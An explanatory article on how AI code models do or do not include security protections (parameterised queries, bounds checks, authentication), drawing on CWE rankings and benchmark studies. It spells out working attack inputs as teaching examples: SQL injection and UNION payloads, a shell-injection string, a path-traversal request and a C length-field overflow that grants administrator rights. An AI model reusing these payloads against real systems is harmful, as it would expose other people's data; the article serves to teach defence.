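# Secure coding defaults in AI-generated code: parameterised queries, bounds checks and authenticated endpoints

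## What a secure default is

A secure default is a protection against attack that a language model includes in a program even when the request doesn't mention security. Models now write much of the world's new code, and people who ask for code usually describe what the program should do without saying what attackers must be prevented from doing. Unless a tool or a reviewer adds a protection later, its presence depends largely on the model's tendencies. Three protections come up often. A parameterised query prevents user input from changing the structure of a database command. A bounds check prevents a program from reading or writing outside the memory that holds its data. An authenticated endpoint is an address where a web program answers requests only from callers who have shown who they are.

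### One request, two answers

Suppose a developer has a web application with user accounts and a database, and types: "write an endpoint that looks up a customer by name". In Python, a model might answer with this:

```python
@app.get("/customers")
def find_customer():
    name = request.args["name"]
    rows = db.execute(
        f"SELECT name, email FROM customers WHERE name = '{name}'")
    return jsonify([dict(r) for r in rows])
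```

Or it might answer with this:

```python
@app.get("/customers")
@login_required
def find_customer():
    name = request.args["name"]
    rows = db.execute(
        "SELECT name, email FROM customers WHERE name = ?", (name,))
    return jsonify([dict(r) for r in rows])
```

Both versions return Alice's record when the developer, already logged in, opens `/customers?name=Alice`, so both pass a fair test of what the developer asked for.

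Now someone else sends `' OR '1'='1` instead of Alice. The first version pastes this between the quotation marks, so the database receives `WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'`. That condition is true for every row, so the database returns the whole customer table, including email addresses, to a person without an account. The second version refuses anyone who has not logged in. It also sends the name separately from the command, so a logged-in attacker who tries the same trick only searches for a customer with that exact text as a name. Sending the name separately also lets it handle a customer called O'Brien, whose apostrophe breaks the first version, though a test on Alice would never show this. The second version still lets any logged-in user look up any customer, and whether that is acceptable depends on who the users are.

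The name in the web address is untrusted input, meaning data that an attacker may have chosen. Form fields, uploaded files and network packets are untrusted too. The name crosses the boundary into the program at `request.args["name"]`. After that line it sits in an ordinary variable, and nothing in Python marks it as dangerous. If the endpoint were written in C, it might copy the name into a 64-byte block of memory and would then also need to check the length, which Python does automatically. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), a set of test tasks for web backends, bases its security tests on the same threat, in which untrusted users send malicious requests to the finished program from outside, and a single successful attack proves the program insecure.

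### Requirements that nobody wrote down

A developer who asks for code to "look up a customer by name" has stated one requirement. The developer would surely agree that strangers must not be able to read the customer table, but did not state that requirement.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsaid, Unsafe?*, give this idea a precise form in a study of models that write hardware designs. They call a constraint an implicit security obligation if a safe implementation must satisfy it and the written specification does not entail it. Let O(w) be the set of obligations that a design must meet to be free of a weakness w, and let content(s) be the constraints that a specification s states. The specification is incomplete with respect to w when

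there is an obligation o in O(w) such that content(s) ⊬ o,

that is, when at least one obligation does not follow from what the specification states. The test is entailment, and the word "security" plays no part in it. A developer who asks for "only customers whose name equals the text exactly, whatever characters it contains" has ruled out the trick above without mentioning attackers at all.

Such gaps can arise without carelessness. Yang and colleagues examined OpenTitan, an open-source chip project that requires designers to list their security countermeasures. Of the 31 components with the relevant configuration file, 28 listed countermeasures there, 283 in total, and none appeared only in the functional description. A human designer can consult that file, but a model given only the functional description cannot. The three other projects that supplied designs for the study kept no such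 record.

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) distinguishes two failures that can lead to an insecure answer. In a capability failure, the model could not implement the protection. In a specification failure, it could have, but did not infer that the task required it. When the protection is as small as a question-mark placeholder in a query, a specification failure is much more likely, but a low benchmark score alone does not show which failure occurred.

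Users may not notice that the code is insecure either. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), on software that people build by prompting an AI agent, warns that agents may not raise security requirements that the request leaves out, and that users without security expertise are badly placed to spot the flaws. Ordinary checks may also miss them. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) studied coding agents, which are models that read and edit files, run commands and work through a task in many steps. In every failure the study confirmed, the code satisfied the visible checks but missed the security purpose of the task. The paper calls this pattern "security-compliance decoupling".

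The placeholder in the second answer is an example of a secure idiom, a standard way of writing an operation so that a whole class of attack fails. A programmer could instead search each name for quotation marks and suspicious words, but this would stop only the attacks the programmer had thought of. The placeholder doesn't depend on an up-to-date list of attacks, because no value of `name` can change the structure of the query. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) likewise wants software makers across the industry to remove recurring weaknesses at the source, which would take the burden off the people who defend the finished systems.

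A secure default is a secure idiom that the model uses when the request does not mention security. Whether a line of code is evidence of a default therefore depends on the prompt. If the developer adds "and protect it against SQL injection", a parameterised query in the answer shows that the model can follow an instruction, but we can't infer what it would have written without that instruction.

### The CWE and OWASP lists

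Security engineers refer to the mistakes behind attacks by their numbers in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue that the US non-profit MITRE maintains with a wide community of contributors. MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0*, published in October 2026, holds 956 weaknesses. A vulnerability is a specific problem in a specific product, and the weakness behind it, as MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* explains, helps to explain what allowed it to happen. The vulnerability in the first version of the customer endpoint stems from CWE-89, SQL injection, a weakness that a great many other programs share.

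MITRE also ranks weaknesses by their frequency and average severity. Its newest ranking, the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), is based on 39,080 public vulnerability records from June 2024 to June 2025. Eight weaknesses relate most directly to the three idioms. The table's last column counts vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have already exploited.

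| Secure idiom | Main weaknesses | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2024 | Known exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameterised query | CWE-89, SQL injection | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bounds check | CWE-787, out-of-bounds write | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| | CWE-125, out-of-bounds read | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| | CWE-190, integer overflow | 30 | 23 | 2 |
| Authenticated endpoint, with authorisation | CWE-306, missing authentication for a critical function | 21 | 25 | 11 |
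| | CWE-862, missing authorisation | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| | CWE-863, incorrect authorisation | 17 | 18 | 4 |
| | CWE-639, bypass through a key that the user controls | 24 | 30 | 0 |

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation decides whether they may perform a given action on a given object. The last row covers cases such as changing a customer number in a web address to read somebody else's record. Integer overflow, in which a number grows past the largest value its type can hold and wraps round, belongs with bounds checks because a wrapped length can wrongly pass the check. Integer overflow has dropped out of the Top 25 and now appears in MITRE's *2025 “On the Cusp”* (2025), which lists places 26 to 40.

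All four access-control weaknesses rose and all three memory weaknesses fell, but this is weak evidence of a real trend because MITRE changed how it classifies weaknesses. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), earlier rankings grouped specific weaknesses into a simplified set of 130, and the 2025 ranking did not. Three kinds of buffer overflow are now ranked separately, at 11, 14 and 16, and some of those flaws would probably have counted as out-of-bounds writes before. MITRE says this change does not explain the fall in integer overflow, so that fall may be real. Missing authentication is 21st overall but fourth in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2025), which considers only flaws that attackers are known to have used.

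The other list developers often encounter is the OWASP Top 10, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project. It covers only web applications, and its ten broad categories include 248 CWEs. The current edition (OWASP, 2025) ranks Broken Access Control first, Injection fifth and Authentication Failures seventh. Eight categories come from test data on more than 2.8 million applications. The other two come from a survey of practitioners, because it can take years before anyone can test for a new weakness at scale.

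The OWASP Top Ten has no separate category for memory errors, which makes sense for a list about web applications, since most web languages check bounds automatically. Stack Overflow's *Making the OWASP Top Ten in the vibe code era* (2026), an interview with Tanya Janca of the OWASP team, reports that the team added memory safety and vibe coding as "awareness items" outside the ranking.

### How a code model comes to write one form or the other

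A code model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) given the text so far. It writes a program by choosing one likely token after another. In pretraining, developers adjust the network to predict the next token across a huge body of text and code, in which both versions of the customer lookup appear many times. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on examples of the output they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For code, the score often comes from running tests, and both versions get full marks on a test that only looks up Alice. After the model has written `WHERE name =`, a pasted-in name and a question mark are both plausible continuations, and the combined training determines how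 likely each one is. A strong secure default means that the model is much more likely to choose the safe form, even when nothing in the prompt encourages it.

### Two pass rates

The same request can produce different answers, so researchers measure a default by how often it occurs. The functional pass rate is the share of tasks whose solution passes all functional tests, and the secure pass rate is the share whose solution also passes the security tests. Papers call the functional rate pass@1, func@1 or FuncPass, and the secure rate sec_pass@1, func-sec@1 or SecPass.

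*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) samples n = 100 answers to each task. If p answers pass the functional tests and b pass both the functional and security tests, the task's functional rate is p/n and its secure rate is b/n. The paper averages each rate over all tasks. For example, if 90 of 100 customer endpoints find Alice and 60 of those also withstand attack, the rates are 0.90 and 0.60. Researchers call the difference, 0.30, the functionality-security gap. It is the chance that a developer who accepts the first answer gets an endpoint that works but does not withstand attack. On 119 tasks that never mention security, the newest flagship models of seven families had gaps between 0.13 and 0.28.

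The "1" stands for a single attempt. More generally, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers passes:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − p, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, so that the fraction is the chance of drawing k failures. Replacing p with b gives the secure version. In the example, ten attempts would include at least one secure endpoint more than 99.9% of the time. A high k therefore shows whether a model can write the safe form at all. For defaults, k = 1 is the number to look at, because most developers do not ask ten times and compare.

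Scoring code on security alone is misleading because an empty program cannot be exploited. If the body of the customer endpoint were just `return jsonify([])`, it would never touch the database, so injection would be impossible and the code would get a perfect security score. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) raises this objection, and the problem also occurs in practice. In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026), a static analyser (a tool that looks for vulnerabilities without running the code) rated 98.5% of the output of one method, PromSec, as secure, but 60% of that output did not work and only 13.3% passed both the analysers and the functional tests.

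Some papers report the share of working answers that are secure. This helps show where the vulnerabilities are, but a model that safely solved one easy task in a hundred and failed the rest would score 100%. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) concludes that researchers should optimise the combined score, which seems right for comparing models. The combined score still depends on which attacks the testers thought to try. One successful exploit proves that a program is insecure, but a program that withstands every exploit tried may still be vulnerable to others, so Vero and colleagues treat their exploit results as an upper bound on security.

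## Parameterised queries and injection attacks

The unsafe customer lookup in the previous section pastes the visitor's text into the database command, which exposes the whole customer table. An attacker can also use this flaw to read tables the page was never meant to show.

### One attack, step by step

Suppose the database also has a `staff` table with the columns `username` and `password_hash`. The unsafe endpoint builds its command like this:

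```python
query = f"SELECT name, email FROM customers WHERE name = '{name}'"
```

The attacker sends this instead of a name:

```
' UNION SELECT username, password_hash FROM staff --
```

Python pastes it in, and the database receives:

```sql
SELECT name, email FROM customers WHERE name = ''
UNION SELECT username, password_hash FROM staff --'
```

The attacker's first character, a quotation mark, closes the text that the developer opened. The database therefore looks for a customer with an empty name, finds none, and treats everything after the mark as part of the command. `UNION` adds the rows of a second query, which works here because both queries ask for two columns. The two hyphens start a comment, which hides the developer's leftover quotation mark. Otherwise that mark would cause a syntax error. The endpoint then returns something like this:

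```json
[{"name": "admin", "email": "$2b$12$Kq9..."},
 {"name": "priya", "email": "$2b$12$x7R..."}]
```

The password hashes appear under "email" because a union takes its column names from the first query. An attacker can now try to crack them offline. The attacker had to know the table and column names, but these are often easy to guess, and most databases keep a list of their tables that the same trick can read.

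### Parse first, bind afterwards

The parameterised version keeps the name out of the command:

```python
rows = db.execute(
    "SELECT name, email FROM customers WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

The driver (the library that connects the program to the database) first sends the text with the question mark still in it. The database parses this text, working out the structure of the command: two columns from one table, with one condition that compares `name` to a value it doesn't have yet. The database binds the value only after parsing, putting it into the slot that the question mark reserved. It therefore doesn't parse the attacker's string as SQL, and the endpoint returns an empty list because no customer has that name.

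Some database drivers only imitate parameterised queries. With certain settings of PDO, a standard database interface for PHP, the driver escapes the values (rewrites special characters so that the database treats them as ordinary text), inserts them into the query text and sends one complete string. The guide *SQL Injection and Prepared Statements* recommends turning this emulation off, because it relies on the driver's escaping for protection instead of keeping the values separate from the query.

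In the US government's official statement on parameterised queries, the secure-by-design alert *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), CISA and the FBI urge software makers to enforce these queries across their applications, with help from libraries that make them the default. The agencies issued the alert after attackers used SQL injection in a file transfer product to reach thousands of organisations. They call the alternative, removing dangerous characters from the input, "brittle" and often possible to bypass. Human developers were still making this mistake twenty years after MySQL, a widely used database, introduced prepared statements (the database feature behind parameterised queries) in 2004.

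### What a parameter cannot stand for

A placeholder stands for one value. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* lists table names, column names and the sort direction as parts of a query that a placeholder cannot replace. The database needs these when it parses the query, to check that the column exists and to plan how to fetch the rows. A model that has learned "use a question mark for user input" can therefore still make mistakes on ordinary requests.

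Under the simple rule, a query for a customer list that visitors can sort would use `ORDER BY ?`. In SQLite, a small database that many applications embed, this runs without an error but doesn't sort anything, because the database treats the text "email" as a constant that is the same for every row. An obvious repair is to paste the visitor's text into the query, but this allows injection again. An attacker can put a conditional expression after `ORDER BY` and work out secrets one character at a time from the order of the returned rows.

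The safe solution is an allow-list, a fixed set of permitted choices:

```python
SORT_COLUMNS = {"name": "name", "email": "email", "joined": "created_at"}

column = SORT_COLUMNS.get(request.args.get("sort"), "name")
direction = "DESC" if request.args.get("dir") == "desc" else "ASC"
rows = db.execute(
    f"SELECT name, email FROM customers ORDER BY {column} {direction}")
```

This code still builds the query by pasting strings together, so a crude checker might flag it. But only strings the developer wrote can reach the query. The visitor's text selects among them, and the code sorts by name if that text is unexpected. OWASP recommends the same approach, and MITRE notes that if/else or switch statements can implement it.

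Paragon Initiative Enterprises, a software company, suggests a looser check for table names that accepts only letters, digits and underscores, beginning with a letter. This prevents injection because no such name can end one part of a command and begin another. But a visitor could still choose any table whose name passes the check, such as `staff`. An allow-list is better for sort columns and table names because it prevents injection and also limits which ones the visitor can choose.

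Lists of variable length cause a different problem. A developer who wants all customers with certain ID numbers can't put the whole list into `IN (?)`, because one placeholder holds one value. The code has to produce as many placeholders as there are values:

```python
marks = ", ".join("?" for _ in ids)
rows = db.execute(
    f"SELECT name, email FROM customers WHERE id IN ({marks})", ids)
```

A list of three IDs produces `IN (?, ?, ?)`. The text pasted into the query contains only question marks and commas, whatever the visitor sent. An empty list needs separate handling because many databases reject `IN ()`.

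`LIKE` searches accept a parameter, but they treat `%` as a match for any run of characters and `_` as a match for any single character. If the code binds the visitor's search term followed by `%`, the visitor can't change the command but can still supply extra wildcards. This may be harmless in an ordinary search box. But if the developer requires at least three letters so that nobody can list the whole table, a visitor can get round the rule by typing `%%%` unless the code also checks that the characters are letters. The code can prevent this by placing an escape character before each wildcard in the term, and before any escape character already in it, and declaring that character with SQL's `ESCAPE` keyword.

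Many projects use an object-relational mapper (ORM), a library that presents database rows as ordinary objects and writes the SQL itself, normally with parameters. Most ORMs also accept handwritten queries, and there the developer can bring the old mistake back. One of OWASP's examples is for Hibernate, an ORM for Java:

```java
// unsafe
session.createQuery("from Inventory where productID='" + input + "'");

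// safe
session.createQuery("from Inventory where productID=:productid")
       .setParameter("productid", input);
```

Stored data needs the same care as data from a new request. NocoBase, a platform for building applications without writing code, had a vulnerability (CVE-2026-41640) in which two features pasted values from records into queries. An attacker who created a record with a malicious key could change the query that later used it. *AuraForge* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, examines four agents' solutions to this problem. All four solutions used parameters, each in a different way, but failed the human-written tests, which required the exact SQL of the historical fix. They passed a second set of tests, which planted a secret in another table and tried to read it through a crafted key. A benchmark with only the first set would have recorded four failures, even though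 none of the solutions leaked data.

### Shell commands and web pages

*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) covers SQL injection alongside command injection, cross-site scripting and path traversal. In each case, poorly checked input reaches a sensitive function. The first three also have a similar remedy, which is to keep data separate from instructions.

A shell is a program that interprets typed commands, and in most shells a semicolon ends one command and begins the next. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, asked several AI tools for a function that pings a web address to see whether it responds. IBM's watsonx wrote a version built around this line:

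```python
os.system("ping " + url)
```

If `url` is `example.com; cat /etc/passwd`, the shell pings the site and then prints the server's list of user accounts. This is operating system command injection (CWE-78). The safe idiom is an argument array:

```python
subprocess.run(["ping", "-c", "1", "--", host])
```

Here the operating system starts `ping` directly, without a shell, and passes each item of the list as one argument, so `ping` looks for a host with a semicolon in its name and fails. A program may still interpret an argument that begins with a hyphen as an option, but many programs treat the `--` as the end of the options.

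Amazon's CodeWhisperer answered the same request with input checks and `subprocess.run`. When Morkonda and colleagues explicitly asked watsonx to validate and sanitise the input, it produced comparable checks. Watsonx could write the protection, so its first answer was what Farinha calls a specification failure.

In cross-site scripting (CWE-79), an attacker's text becomes part of a web page and runs as a program in other people's browsers. A comment that contains `<script>` is the standard example. HTML has no equivalent of binding, since the browser receives the page as a single text. Instead, a template engine such as Jinja, which Flask uses, can escape each value as it inserts it:

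```html
<p>{{ comment }}</p>
```

The template engine turns `<` into `&lt;`, so the browser displays the character instead of starting a tag. OWASP strongly discourages escaping as a defence for SQL, partly because it depends so much on the particular database. In HTML, it works well when the engine applies it to every value automatically, so the developer can't forget it. But this escaping is designed for ordinary page text and doesn't make a value safe inside a script or as the address of a link, where `javascript:` can run code without any character that the engine would escape. Developers can also switch escaping off for values they trust. CISA and the FBI have issued a similar alert about cross-site scripting, as IBM's *CISA and FBI release secure by design alert on cross-site scripting* reports.

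### Why file paths need a different check

Morkonda and colleagues also asked for a page that sends back an image from the `images` folder. The code that Google's Gemini wrote put the visitor's file name into the path `images/{name}` and sent whatever file was there. This vulnerability, called path traversal (CWE-22), may let a visitor get the server's account list by asking for `../../etc/passwd`, because `..` means "one folder up" in a path.

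Separating data from instructions doesn't help here. The program already passes the path to the operating system as data, and the path contains no hidden command. It is a perfectly valid path to a file that the visitor shouldn't have. The program therefore has to check where the path leads:

```python
base = Path("images").resolve()
target = (base / name).resolve()
if not target.is_relative_to(base):
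    abort(404)
```

`resolve()` follows every `..` and every link to another location, and the code then tests whether the result is still inside the folder. The test has to follow resolution because the unresolved path begins with `images`. Comparing the resolved paths as plain text would wrongly accept a neighbouring folder called `images-private`, which begins with the same letters. Some of the generated code in the study checked only that the file name contained the expected extension, which an attacker can easily arrange. For the image request, watsonx used Flask's `send_from_directory`, which performs the containment check itself.

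### Where injection persists in generated code

Models now handle simple database queries well. Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, gave nine open-weight models (whose trained weights anyone can download) a range of security-sensitive tasks without asking for security. For database queries, 88% of the answers used query parameters and none pasted input into the SQL. By comparison, four of eight human answers from the programming site Stack Overflow used parameters. The models also escaped HTML automatically in all 12 answers to the HTML task. But 42% of their answers to a shell task invoked the shell directly, and 42% of their answers to a file-serving task risked path traversal.

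These samples are small, and Rashidi detected the patterns with regular expressions, which can't show whether the code uses a protection correctly. But a second experiment had a similar result. When the models had to repair vulnerable code, they fixed SQL injection in 27 of 28 attempts and path traversal in only 6 of 13. Rashidi's explanation is that a parameterised query is a standard replacement for something already in the code, whereas a path check is an addition that the model must come up with. This seems plausible and would also explain why a sort column is harder to protect than a customer's name.

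Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) looked at complete web applications and recorded which requested features tended to come with which vulnerabilities. They generated 1,050 programs with six models from the second half of 2025 and scanned them with two static analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep. For each model they then built a table that links visible features, such as "sort results", to recurring findings. A link had to occur at least three times to count. The injection and path findings in these tables are as follows:

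| Model | Features with recurring SQL injection | Features with recurring path injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | save record | create backup, download file |
| GPT-5.2 | import from file, load next page | download file, fetch data, upload file |
| Gemini 3 Pro | none listed | create backup |
| Gemini 3 Flash | none listed | none listed |
| Composer (Cursor) | search filter, sort results, register account, view order status | create backup, delete record, download file |
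| Grok (xAI) | search, load next page, fetch data, save record, update record, view profile, login token | delete record, download file, upload file |

The tables don't show the code behind each finding, so they can't confirm whether the limits of parameters explain the findings for sorting, filtering and paging, where a query often changes shape from one request to the next. Those limits are a less likely explanation for account registration, which needs no unusual SQL. An empty cell is also weak evidence of safety, because the tables show only the top findings for each feature and the ranking is designed to give less weight to findings that are common everywhere.

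The models' coding habits are regular enough for an attacker to use. Someone who knows which model wrote a site can browse it, note its features and look up the likely flaws. On new applications, at least one prediction matched a CodeQL finding 69.4% of the time, compared with 10.1% for the same number of random guesses. Rewording a request removed many findings, but between 12% and 36% of a model's findings for a task, depending on the model, appeared under more than one wording. Kordonsky and colleagues also report that findings recur more across different kinds of application than within one kind, and infer that the models have general coding habits. However, the pool of other applications is about four times as large and offers more chances for a match, which weakens the comparison. The findings are scanner alerts, not demonstrated attacks. In a manual audit, 82% of the CodeQL alerts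 and 74% of the Semgrep alerts were genuine.

Research on newer models gives less detail on injection. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had coding agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 build 400 web applications. Half the prompts included a paragraph of security requirements, including the use of parameterised queries. High-severity findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 without the paragraph to 54 with it, but Andročec doesn't report how many in either group were SQL injection.

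In the 32-model comparison by Santos de Moura and colleagues, which includes models from mid-2026, most models still write code that is vulnerable to two less well-known kinds of injection. In log injection (CWE-117), an attacker forges a new entry in the program's log by putting a line break in some input. In HTTP response splitting (CWE-113), line breaks in a response header let the attacker write further headers and even the body of the page. The line break plays the same role in these attacks as the quotation mark does in SQL injection, but developers have no safeguard as familiar as SQL's placeholders.

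### Does parameterised code also need input validation?

The study by Morkonda and colleagues appeared in 2026 but tested tools from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3, so its scores are out of date. It remains useful for a claim about what counts as SQL injection. It gave seven tools the same 81 requests for Python code and found 995 vulnerabilities in the 567 answers. Of these, 51 were SQL injection, 3 command injection, 23 cross-site scripting and 66 path traversal.

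The count of 51 SQL injection cases may be too high. CodeQL found none, so the researchers asked GPT-4o to look for them, and all 51 rest on GPT-4o's judgement. At least one was a real vulnerability, a query with external input pasted in. But in discussing these cases, the researchers also fault code that uses parameters for lacking further defences such as input validation. If GPT-4o applied the same standard, some of the 51 answers were not open to injection. The command injection count appears too low. The paper uses the watsonx ping function as an example of command injection, but its results table lists no cases for watsonx. CodeQL may have missed this one because the function stands alone, with no web request from which to trace the input.

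If a query binds all its values, validating them adds no protection against injection. The attack in this section failed because the database had already parsed the query, and any other string would have failed too. Validation can't replace binding either, because a rule for names has to accept O'Brien, which contains the same apostrophe that began the attack. OWASP warns that validated data is not necessarily safe to paste into a query, but still recommends validation everywhere as a secondary defence.

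Validating input is good practice because it can reject a negative quantity or a date in the wrong century, and it may stop a harmful string that another part of the program would later paste into a log or a shell command. A placeholder cannot stand in for a sort column, so validation against an allow-list is the main defence there, and omitting it creates an injection vulnerability. A fair test of generated code would therefore count a missing check as an SQL injection vulnerability when the input can reach the text of the query, but not when the code binds the input as a value.

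## Bounds checks and memory errors

The placeholder that prevents SQL injection is in the same line as the query. Memory errors in C and C++ are harder to prevent because the line that copies data often doesn't show the size of the destination buffer. Unlike Python, C also leaves bounds checks to the programmer.

### A packet with a false length

Suppose a server written in C receives a packet whenever somebody logs in. The first four bytes give the length of the user's name, and the name follows. The server copies the name into a session record:

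```c
struct session {
    char name[64];
    int  restricted;      /* 1 = ordinary user, 0 = administrator */
};

int read_name(struct session *s, const uint8_t *pkt, size_t pkt_len)
{
    uint32_t len = read_u32(pkt);      /* first four bytes */
    memcpy(s->name, pkt + 4, len);
    s->name[len] = '\0';               /* C strings end with a zero byte */
    return 0;
}
```

An attacker sends a length of 67, then 64 letters and three zero bytes. The letters fill `name`. The field `restricted` comes next in memory, so the three zeros overwrite its first three bytes, and the zero that ends the string overwrites the fourth. This changes `restricted` from 1 to 0, which makes the attacker an administrator. This is an out-of-bounds write (CWE-787). A longer name would also overwrite whatever lies after the session record. If the record is on the stack, where running functions keep their variables,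 this may include the address where the program continues when a function finishes. An attacker who can replace that address may be able to run code of their choice.

The same line can also read past the end of the packet. If the attacker sends a length of 60 but only five letters, `memcpy` copies the other 55 bytes from the memory that follows. If the server then displays the name, the attacker may see part of another user's data. This is an out-of-bounds read (CWE-125), the weakness behind Heartbleed, a 2014 vulnerability in the OpenSSL encryption library.

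The function therefore has to compare the length with both the packet and the buffer:

```c
    if (pkt_len < 4) return -1;
    uint32_t len = read_u32(pkt);
    if (len > pkt_len - 4) return -1;        /* longer than the packet */
    if (len >= sizeof s->name) return -1;    /* no room for name and zero byte */
```

### Two checks that look right

A programmer might write the last line with `>` instead of `>=`:

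```c
    if (len > sizeof s->name) return -1;
```

This check rejects a name of 65 letters but accepts one of 64, which fills the buffer exactly, so the final zero byte lands on the first byte of `restricted`. Most computers store the number 1 as the bytes 1, 0, 0, 0, so clearing the first byte turns it into 0, and anyone with a 64-letter name becomes an administrator. This off-by-one error (CWE-193) causes another out-of-bounds write.

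The other faulty check remembers the zero byte:

```c
    if (len + 4 > pkt_len || len + 1 > sizeof s->name) return -1;
```

It reads like a description of the requirement that the header and name fit in the packet and the name and zero byte fit in the buffer, but it fails if the attacker sends 4,294,967,295, the largest number that `len` can hold. `len + 4` then wraps round to 3 and `len + 1` wraps round to 0, so both comparisons pass. `memcpy` tries to copy four gigabytes, and the server almost certainly crashes. This is an integer overflow (CWE-190). The correct version avoids it by first checking that the subtraction is safe, then doing arithmetic only on `pkt_len`, which the attacker can't make arbitrarily large.

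All of these versions, including the one with no check at all, work when Alice logs in.

### Why the right bound is hard to find

A model can write `WHERE name = ?` without any other information about the program, but to write a bounds check it needs the size of the buffer. In the example, `sizeof s->name` gives the correct size because the record's definition includes it. If the function instead received a plain pointer, `char *dst`, then `sizeof dst` would be the size of the pointer itself, usually 8 bytes. The real limit would depend on which code allocated the memory and what the caller guarantees, and that information might be in another file or only in a comment.

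Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, give a small example. They asked students to write a function that turns a shopping list item into text and stores it in a buffer supplied by the caller. The function's declaration doesn't mention the buffer's size. The limit of 100 characters appears only as a constant, `MAX_ITEM_PRINT_LEN`, near the top of the file. One student submitted an AI suggestion that used `sprintf`, which writes as much text as the item's name requires. It passed the basic tests. The safe form uses `snprintf` with the constant as its limit:

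```c
snprintf(str, MAX_ITEM_PRINT_LEN, "%d * %s @ $%.2f ea",
         item->quantity, item->item_name, item->price);
```

A rule such as "always use `snprintf`" isn't enough. The call prevents an overflow only if the size passed to it is no larger than the buffer. It also returns the length the full text would have had, so code that uses the result as an index can still write outside the buffer. Another common replacement, `strncpy`, leaves out the final zero byte when the text fills the buffer. Cutting the text short may also be wrong in itself, for example if it makes two long user names identical.

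Models can also get the arithmetic wrong. Tihanyi et al. (2025), in *Vulnerability Detection*, gave several models a short program, and every model reported that a sum could overflow. ESBMC, a formal checker that translates a program into logical formulas and searches for an input that breaks a safety rule, took 0.73 seconds to show that it couldn't. Those models date from early 2025 or earlier, so current models may well do better on the same program.

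### Memory errors in generated C and C++

*Lost at C* was also the first randomised experiment on whether an AI assistant makes people's code less secure. It is now of historical interest because its assistant was an early OpenAI Codex model that suggested a few lines at a time. Fifty-eight students completed code for analysis, half of them with the assistant. They had two weeks to write 11 functions, and three of the researchers read the submissions without knowing which group each came from.

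The researchers tested whether the assistant raised the number of severe bugs per line by more than 10%. For functions that compiled, they could rule this out (p = 0.04). For functions that also passed the tests, the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Students with the assistant wrote 204 functions that compiled, containing 451 severe bugs, while the other group wrote 139, containing 290. The number of severe bugs per function was similar (2.21 and 2.09), but the assisted group produced more in total because it finished more functions.

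A more recent comparison with human code is less favourable to the models. In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) collected 8,918 C++ solutions to programming contest problems, some written by people and some by three open-weight models from 2024 and early 2025. They ran the programs with sanitisers, compiler features that add checks to report memory errors and overflows as they happen. The sanitisers found errors in 9.3% of the models' programs and 2.6% of the human ones. Integer overflows occurred in 5.05% of the models' programs and 0.66% of the human ones, and heap buffer overflows in 2.39% and 0.24%. Out-of-bounds reads were more common in the human code.

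The human solutions had all been accepted in contests, whereas the models' solutions were single attempts, and only 19% of those tested passed every available test. Mahmud and colleagues adjusted for this and still found about twice the odds of an error in the models' code. But among programs that passed every test, 1.8% of the models' programs had an error, compared with 3.6% of the human ones. The second comparison is more relevant to a developer who discards code that fails its tests, though it rests on only 41 faulty programs.

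Mahmud and colleagues also ran ESBMC, which reported violations in 56.9% of the models' programs and 60.1% of the human programs that it could decide. ESBMC and the sanitisers agreed on only 120 of the 1,817 programs that at least one of them flagged. One reason is that ESBMC considers inputs that the contest rules exclude. In one solution, for example, it found that `n - 1` overflows when `n` is the smallest possible integer. The code is safe under the contest rules, but an attacker who controls `n` could trigger the overflow.

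We should be cautious about some widely quoted figures. In the FormAI dataset, the checker ESBMC labelled 51.2% of GPT-3.5's C programs as vulnerable, but the dataset had no human code for comparison. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the checker and its uses, describes the defects in that dataset as similar in kind to those in human code. In *Decalage* (2026), which examines code from small language models, most of the violations that ESBMC reported were in its own simplified models of the C++ library, so the researchers didn't count them as defects in the generated code.

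Results on contest programs are also weak evidence of what models do in real projects. In *SecRepoBench*, Shen, Dilgren and colleagues (2025) took 318 places in 27 open-source C and C++ projects where developers had once fixed a vulnerability. They removed the code around each fix, described its function without mentioning security, and asked models and coding agents to fill the gap. They then tested each completion with the project's own tests and an input that had crashed the vulnerable version, found by a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs in search of crashes. Running the code avoids relying on static analysers, which the CWEval benchmark had shown to be imprecise at evaluating generated code.

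The best combination, the OpenHands agent with OpenAI's o3, had a functional pass rate of 76.4% and a secure pass rate of 53.5%. Its most common security failure was a missing check, followed by an incorrect check. In the spell checker Hunspell, for instance, the agent used an index without checking that it was less than the word's length, although it could read the code that computed the index. Access to the whole project through OpenHands raised GPT-5's functional pass rate by 25.5 percentage points, but raised the share of its answers that passed the security test by only 4.7 points.

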